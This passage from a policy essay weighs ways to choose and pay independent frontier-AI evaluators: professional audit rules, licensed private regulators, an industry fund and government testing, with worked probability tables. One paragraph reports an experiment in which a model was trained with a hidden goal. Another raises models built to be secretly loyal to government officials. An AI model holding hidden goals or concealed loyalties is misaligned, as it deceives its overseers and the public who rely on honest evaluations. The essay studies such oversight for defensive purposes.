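To detect milder bias, readers would need independent findings to compare with the evaluators' own, like the back-checks in Gujarat. No one has made this comparison for the leading AI evaluators, and the restrictions on publication make it difficult. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that METR first wrote private reports for the companies, which then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. An outsider with access to both the private and public versions could see whether the conclusions had become milder, but not what METR had decided to leave out of both.

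The ties could also damage trust even if every finding is accurate. METR recognises this in its own conflict-of-interest policy, where it tells staff to imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Bak-Coleman applies the same test to the whole field by asking how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the evaluators of oil companies. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charities and some former employees have sold their shares. He answers that the structure matters more than any individual's intentions.

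The comparison shows why people might distrust the evaluators, but Bak-Coleman did not survey anyone to see whether they do. Some of OpenAI's critics seem to trust the evaluators more than the terms they work under. thezvi, for example, calls the four assessors credible partners but argues that OpenAI has not given them what it promised. Wider access would reassure these critics more than new donors would. Wider access alone would probably not satisfy someone who shares Bak-Coleman's concerns, because the same people would still be doing the evaluations.

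## Who should choose and pay AI evaluators?

An evaluator depends on whoever chooses it and whoever pays it. Today AI companies choose their evaluators, and most of the funding comes from donors and the companies.

There are four main proposals for improving on this. AI companies could keep hiring their own auditors, but under strict professional rules. They could buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators that compete for their business. They could pay into a common fund that selects the evaluators. Or public bodies could test the models themselves or appoint the people who do.

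### Companies hire auditors under professional rules

Companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. Brundage and colleagues think companies could do the same with AI auditors. Governments then would not have to supply all the technical experts. A developer also knows its own models best. The Frontier Model Forum argues that developers should bring in assessors at the times and in the depth most likely to produce useful results.

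*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes rules to make this arrangement safer:

- The fee must not depend on the findings, and an audit firm should not get a material share of its revenue from one client. Other professions typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees.
- Lead auditors may not directly own shares in the company they audit. Other members of the team must disclose any they hold.
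- People who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction, must observe a cooling-off period.
- Public registers list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.
- Companies use standard contracts, which makes it harder to shop for a favourable auditor.

The revenue limit would be hard to meet because few companies develop frontier AI. An audit firm would need at least ten equal-paying clients to stay within 10%, or seven to stay within 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that audit firms could find clients outside frontier AI. An evaluator that charges nothing would pass any revenue test but could still fear losing access.

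Cooling-off periods could also exclude too many experts. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let recent employees of an AI company work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, but not lead it. The lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the work, but Brundage and colleagues reply that this could happen under any rules. Making lead auditors sign their findings might discourage it.

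Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of US public companies. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and it could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Like any back-check, a repeat audit would expose inadequate testing and softened findings, provided the second auditor had not helped soften them. The public register could reveal that Alder, Birch and Cedar have the same owner, but only if it listed the owners of audit firms.

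Shared errors would be harder to find. One proposed measure of audit quality is whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This could identify careless auditors, but three auditors who used the same language model to score conversations would do well on it even if they all missed the split requests.

The rules also let the client choose its auditor, so the auditor still has a reason to please the client. Brundage and colleagues call for progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, but they don't yet recommend one because there is so little evidence about which would work.

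### Licensed private regulators compete

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the goals and private regulators work out how to achieve them. Gillian Hadfield is an academic and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. They first proposed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They argue that governments cannot write technical rules fast enough to keep up with AI, and that leaving the rules to industry lets companies decide questions that voters should decide.

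One of their examples is the risk that someone uses an AI model to make biological weapons. The government would require every developer of a frontier model to have a contract, by a set date, with a licensed company that attacks models to find their weaknesses. An expert group would license companies whose tests give high confidence that a model does not help attackers make dangerous toxins. Each developer would choose and pay one of these companies and could later switch to another. The government would keep checking the results and could suspend or revoke a licence.

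Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because every licensed regulator would have to meet the government's goals. Hadfield and Clark expect the prospect of profit to attract investment in better tests and draw engineers out of AI companies. The government might have to supervise only five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and those regulators would have a reason to report rivals that cheated.

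The non-profit Fathom promotes a version in which companies that comply also get protection from lawsuits. Fathom's *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast* describes the hoped-for result as a "race to the top" in safety standards. California's SB 813 began as a bill of this kind, but the text the governor signed in September 2026 only lets a court consider such audits. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers.

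In both versions, the developer still chooses and pays the regulator, but the government decides who is eligible and can put a lenient regulator out of business. A licensing agency could also ask who owns each applicant. It would need to know this to limit any regulator's share of the market, because one owner could otherwise get around the limit by holding several licences.

Free-riding is less of a danger because each developer may need only one regulator, which then has no other regulator to rely on. But customers then get only one opinion. Regulators may use different methods, so one blind spot would be less likely to affect the whole industry, but Marlow's customers would still depend on the method Marlow chose. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that regulators could collude with each other or help their clients cheat. They also warn that two or three AI companies might be too few to support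 a competitive market.

### When would a private regulator make an effort?

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a regulatory market with 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies, each of which tends to copy more successful peers. A regulator can choose strong testing, which costs it 1 unit of profit and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, or weak testing, which costs nothing and catches none. AI companies see which kind of regulator they face before they decide whether to cut corners on safety.

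The government can pay regulators a bounty for catching an unsafe company, or it can pay every regulator and take the money back from those that fail to catch one. Bova and colleagues call the second scheme a vigilant incentive. The table shows what a regulator earns on average under each scheme when the payment is 1.2 units.

| How AI companies behave | Bounty, strong testing | Bounty, weak testing | Vigilant incentive, strong testing | Vigilant incentive, weak testing |
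|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under a strong regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

Bounties fail because companies behave well when they face a strong regulator, so the regulator catches no one, earns nothing and loses what it invested. Regulators then stop investing, and companies go back to cutting corners. Under the vigilant incentive, a strong regulator keeps its payment when companies behave well.

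The payment must be large enough to make strong testing worthwhile. Let g be the payment, r_l and r_h the profits of a weak and a strong regulator before the payment, and p_l the chance that a weak regulator catches an unsafe company. If companies behave well only under a strong regulator, strong testing pays when:

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

If the profit gap is 1 and weak regulators catch no unsafe companies, the payment must exceed 1, so 1.2 is enough. If they caught half, it would have to exceed 1.33. The calculation squares the chance of catching an unsafe company because companies compete in pairs, and the regulator keeps its money only if it catches both.

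Even the vigilant incentive does not keep every regulator testing strongly. If companies become safe whatever the regulator does, weak testing earns 1.2 and strong testing only 0.2. Regulators then become complacent, and companies can start cutting corners again. In the model, very strong testing can also deter companies from taking risks that would benefit society overall. With the settings that Bova and colleagues used, a detection rate of about 60% came closest to the right balance. They also found that, when the risks were uncertain, a regulatory market balanced safety against unnecessary delay better than direct government regulation.

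These results depend on generous assumptions. The model matches companies with regulators and doesn't let a company shop for a lenient one. It also assumes that nobody pays bribes and that the government can discover unsafe companies that a regulator missed. Bova and colleagues accept that governments would need a strong monitoring capacity of their own. Their model is therefore evidence about how to pay regulators, but it doesn't show that competition would keep them honest.

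The result on bounties also applies to paying evaluators only for new weaknesses. Such a scheme would discourage one owner from entering under several names, but it could leave a good evaluator unpaid because its clients had become careful. A basic fee that the evaluator loses if it misses a fault might work better.

### Would verifiers compete on speed and cost?

Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that verifiers would do the minimum the government required and compete to be fast and cheap. He compares them with credit rating agencies before 2008, whose penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened their survival. Fines on auditors can also be small. The accountants of FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, had to pay $745,000.

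Customers may not correct this, because some might also prefer light checks that leave developers more time for new features. If Marlow's model helps someone attack a hospital, the hospital may not be one of Marlow's customers. Scholl also notes that Fathom's verifiers could not impose meaningful penalties without cutting off their own income.

Hadfield and Clark answer that the government must monitor results and be willing to revoke licences. They cite the rating agencies and the oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft as examples of what happens if it does not. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, likewise argue that only governments can do some of the work of governance. But results are much easier to monitor for some risks than for others. A government can count fraudulent bank transactions every month, whereas a biological attack might never happen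 even if every verifier did poor work. For risks like that, officials would have to judge the quality of the tests instead.

Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that a government with the expertise to oversee private verifiers would have much less need for them. That seems too strong, because repeating a sample of tests takes fewer experts than testing every model. Still, the objection is a good reason to doubt that licensing would save governments much effort in the early years, when they would have to learn what good testing looks like.

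Assigning verifiers at random would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. Scholl argues that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests, since a verifier would get the same amount of work whether or not it improved. But verifiers can compete for bonuses instead of clients. In Gujarat, randomly assigned auditors earned more for accurate readings. AI evaluators could similarly receive a basic fee, plus a bonus for finding faults that a trusted checker later confirmed.

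Weil would instead have insurers hire experts to assess the risk. The law would require AI developers to buy liability insurance, and an insurer that underestimated the danger would lose money on claims. Weil points out that fire insurers backed the American product tester Underwriters Laboratories when it began in 1894, because they had to pay when faulty electrical equipment burned down buildings.

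The developer could still choose its insurer, but an insurer that won business by being too lenient would eventually have to pay the resulting claims. This incentive is weaker for the worst disasters. If a catastrophe cost more than the insurer owned, the insurer would go bankrupt and never pay the rest, so it would have little more reason than a hired auditor to take such a risk seriously. Weil therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and wants public oversight of the extreme risks.

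### Companies pay into a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading AI companies each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. They estimated at the time that this would come to between $10 million and $50 million, and compared it with what large US companies typically pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators.

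An evaluator that criticised Marlow could then still get work testing other companies. Marlow could not reward an evaluator with a larger contract or replace it with a more lenient evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate evaluators after a set period, give them a protected way to report interference, and punish companies that retaliated. Marlow might still restrict what an evaluator could see, so the fund would need agreed rules on access.

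The fund would also be well placed to guard against other kinds of false independence. It would know every evaluator's bank account and could check whether Alder, Birch and Cedar had the same owner. It could discourage free-riding by asking for original test records before paying, and make coordination harder by not telling evaluators who else was testing the same model.

The fund could make shared dependence worse, though, because all its evaluators might neglect a risk that it neglected. Koivula and Tlaie want the fund to approve a list of evaluation methods, which could give evaluators the same blind spots. They would let the list change as the technology develops, but reserving part of the budget for methods not on it would probably help more.

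A common fund run by the industry could also just move the conflict of interest to the fund's managers, who would want the companies to keep contributing. Suppose five companies each pay $20 million a year. If one of them, Marlow, withdraws after a critical report, the fund loses 20% of its income, whereas an auditor that Marlow hired directly would lose the whole fee. A single company therefore has less power over the fund than over its own auditor. But the companies share some interests, such as keeping tests cheap and undemanding, and together they could threaten to withdraw all the money.

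Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, to organise the founding members and provide the first money. They rely on the independent administrator, with input from civil society, to protect the fund afterwards. A compulsory levy would protect it better because companies could not stop paying when they disliked a report. The fund could also fill a significant part of its board with people from outside both the AI and the auditing industries, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for their auditor of auditors.

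### Public bodies test the models or appoint who does

A government tester does not depend on Marlow for business. The law can give it a right to see confidential material, and its staff can hold security clearances. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems in industries such as aviation, medical software and finance. Public bodies tended to be more involved where the risks were severe or uncertain, checks were costly and the information was sensitive. For example, public bodies help collect the evidence on cybersecurity at US nuclear plants and judge the results themselves.

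Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part in safety-critical AI tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Under public oversight, private evaluators could audit companies' management and security, and test models by prompting them and reading the answers. This would reserve scarce government experts for the work where secrecy and independence matter most. In the US or the EU, the public body might still need hundreds of employees.

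The nine cases show how governments divide the work, but they don't show which division works best. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether audits by public bodies were more accurate, and they describe their staffing figures as rough estimates.

The evidence that access matters is better. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. The teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only ask it questions failed. A public body with a legal right to this material would have an advantage over an evaluator that has to negotiate for it.

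If one public body did all the testing, no evaluator could pose as several, collude with another or leave the work to the rest. But no other evaluator would catch its mistakes. The government could instead appoint private evaluators, which would add methods and let it compare their findings. These evaluators would have a reason to impress the government rather than Marlow. However, Stein and colleagues warn that many publicly appointed auditors in other industries have conflicts of interest, for example because they also do consulting.

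Governments can have conflicts of interest when they test AI. Dillingham and colleagues worry that a model could be secretly loyal to officials in the US executive branch. The agencies that could test for this belong to the same branch, which also buys AI, licenses chip exports and can bring antitrust cases. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. A company might therefore build in such a loyalty to please the executive branch, without being asked, and the government's testers would have little incentive to expose it.

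Dillingham and colleagues do not claim that anyone has found such a model. They propose a technical team that answers to Congress, and they encourage independent researchers to test publicly available models in the meantime. A congressional team would be less likely to overlook the same faults that an executive agency overlooks, although members of Congress also have political interests. Testers in another country could provide a further check.

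### Five capable evaluators, three with conflicts

Removing Marlow's power to choose its evaluator will not help much if most of the available evaluators have ties to it. Suppose only five can test its model well. One has a consulting contract with Marlow, another shares a major investor with it, and the lead scientist of a third is discussing a job at Marlow.

Assume each of the five has a 70% chance of finding the split requests. An evaluator with a conflict reports the fault only half the time after finding it, so its chance of reporting the fault is 35%. Ten newcomers have no conflicts, but each has only a 30% chance of finding and reporting it. Assume also that the evaluators' findings are independent and that one report is enough to alert customers.

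| Who tests the model | Chance that someone reports the fault |
|---|---|
| One evaluator with a conflict, chosen by Marlow | 35% |
| One drawn at random from the five | 49% |
| One drawn at random from the five and the ten newcomers | 36% |
| One of the two without conflicts | 70% |
| All three with conflicts | 73% |
| Both without conflicts | 91% |

The objection to random assignment is right in this case. A random draw from the five is better than letting Marlow choose, but the chosen evaluator still has a conflict 60% of the time. Drawing three and letting the majority decide is worse, because at least two of the three would have conflicts 70% of the time. Adding newcomers to the draw reduces conflicts but loses so much expertise that the result is almost as bad as Marlow's own choice.

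Excluding evaluators with conflicts before any draw works much better. One independent expert is nearly as likely to report the fault as the three experts with conflicts are combined. A fund or public body could also let one of the three experts with conflicts do a narrow technical job and pass its raw results to the two independent evaluators. If the conflict affected only what that expert wrote and not how hard it searched, the chance of a report would rise from 91% to 97%. These figures are too high if evaluators tend to miss the same faults. If the two independent evaluators' misses had a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of them would report the fault would fall to about 80%.

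Excluding evaluators with conflicts of interest also reduces capacity. Suppose five AI companies each need two evaluators a year, and there are five evaluators who can each test two companies a year. The evaluators have just enough capacity for the ten jobs. If three of them have conflicts with every company, the other two can do only four jobs. But conflicts usually involve particular companies. If each evaluator has conflicts with three companies and each company has two evaluators without conflicts, someone who sees everyone's conflicts can fill all ten jobs without any conflicts. Companies hiring separately might not manage this, because one could take an evaluator that another needed.

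That solution leaves no room for randomness or rotation, so Marlow would get the same two evaluators every year and would know whom to influence. Training newcomers would help, and Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting academic researchers, including graduate students, who already have many of the necessary technical skills. If two newcomers without conflicts became as capable as the original five, Marlow's list would grow from two independent evaluators to four. A fund or public body could then choose from six pairs, and Marlow could not know in advance which pair it would get.
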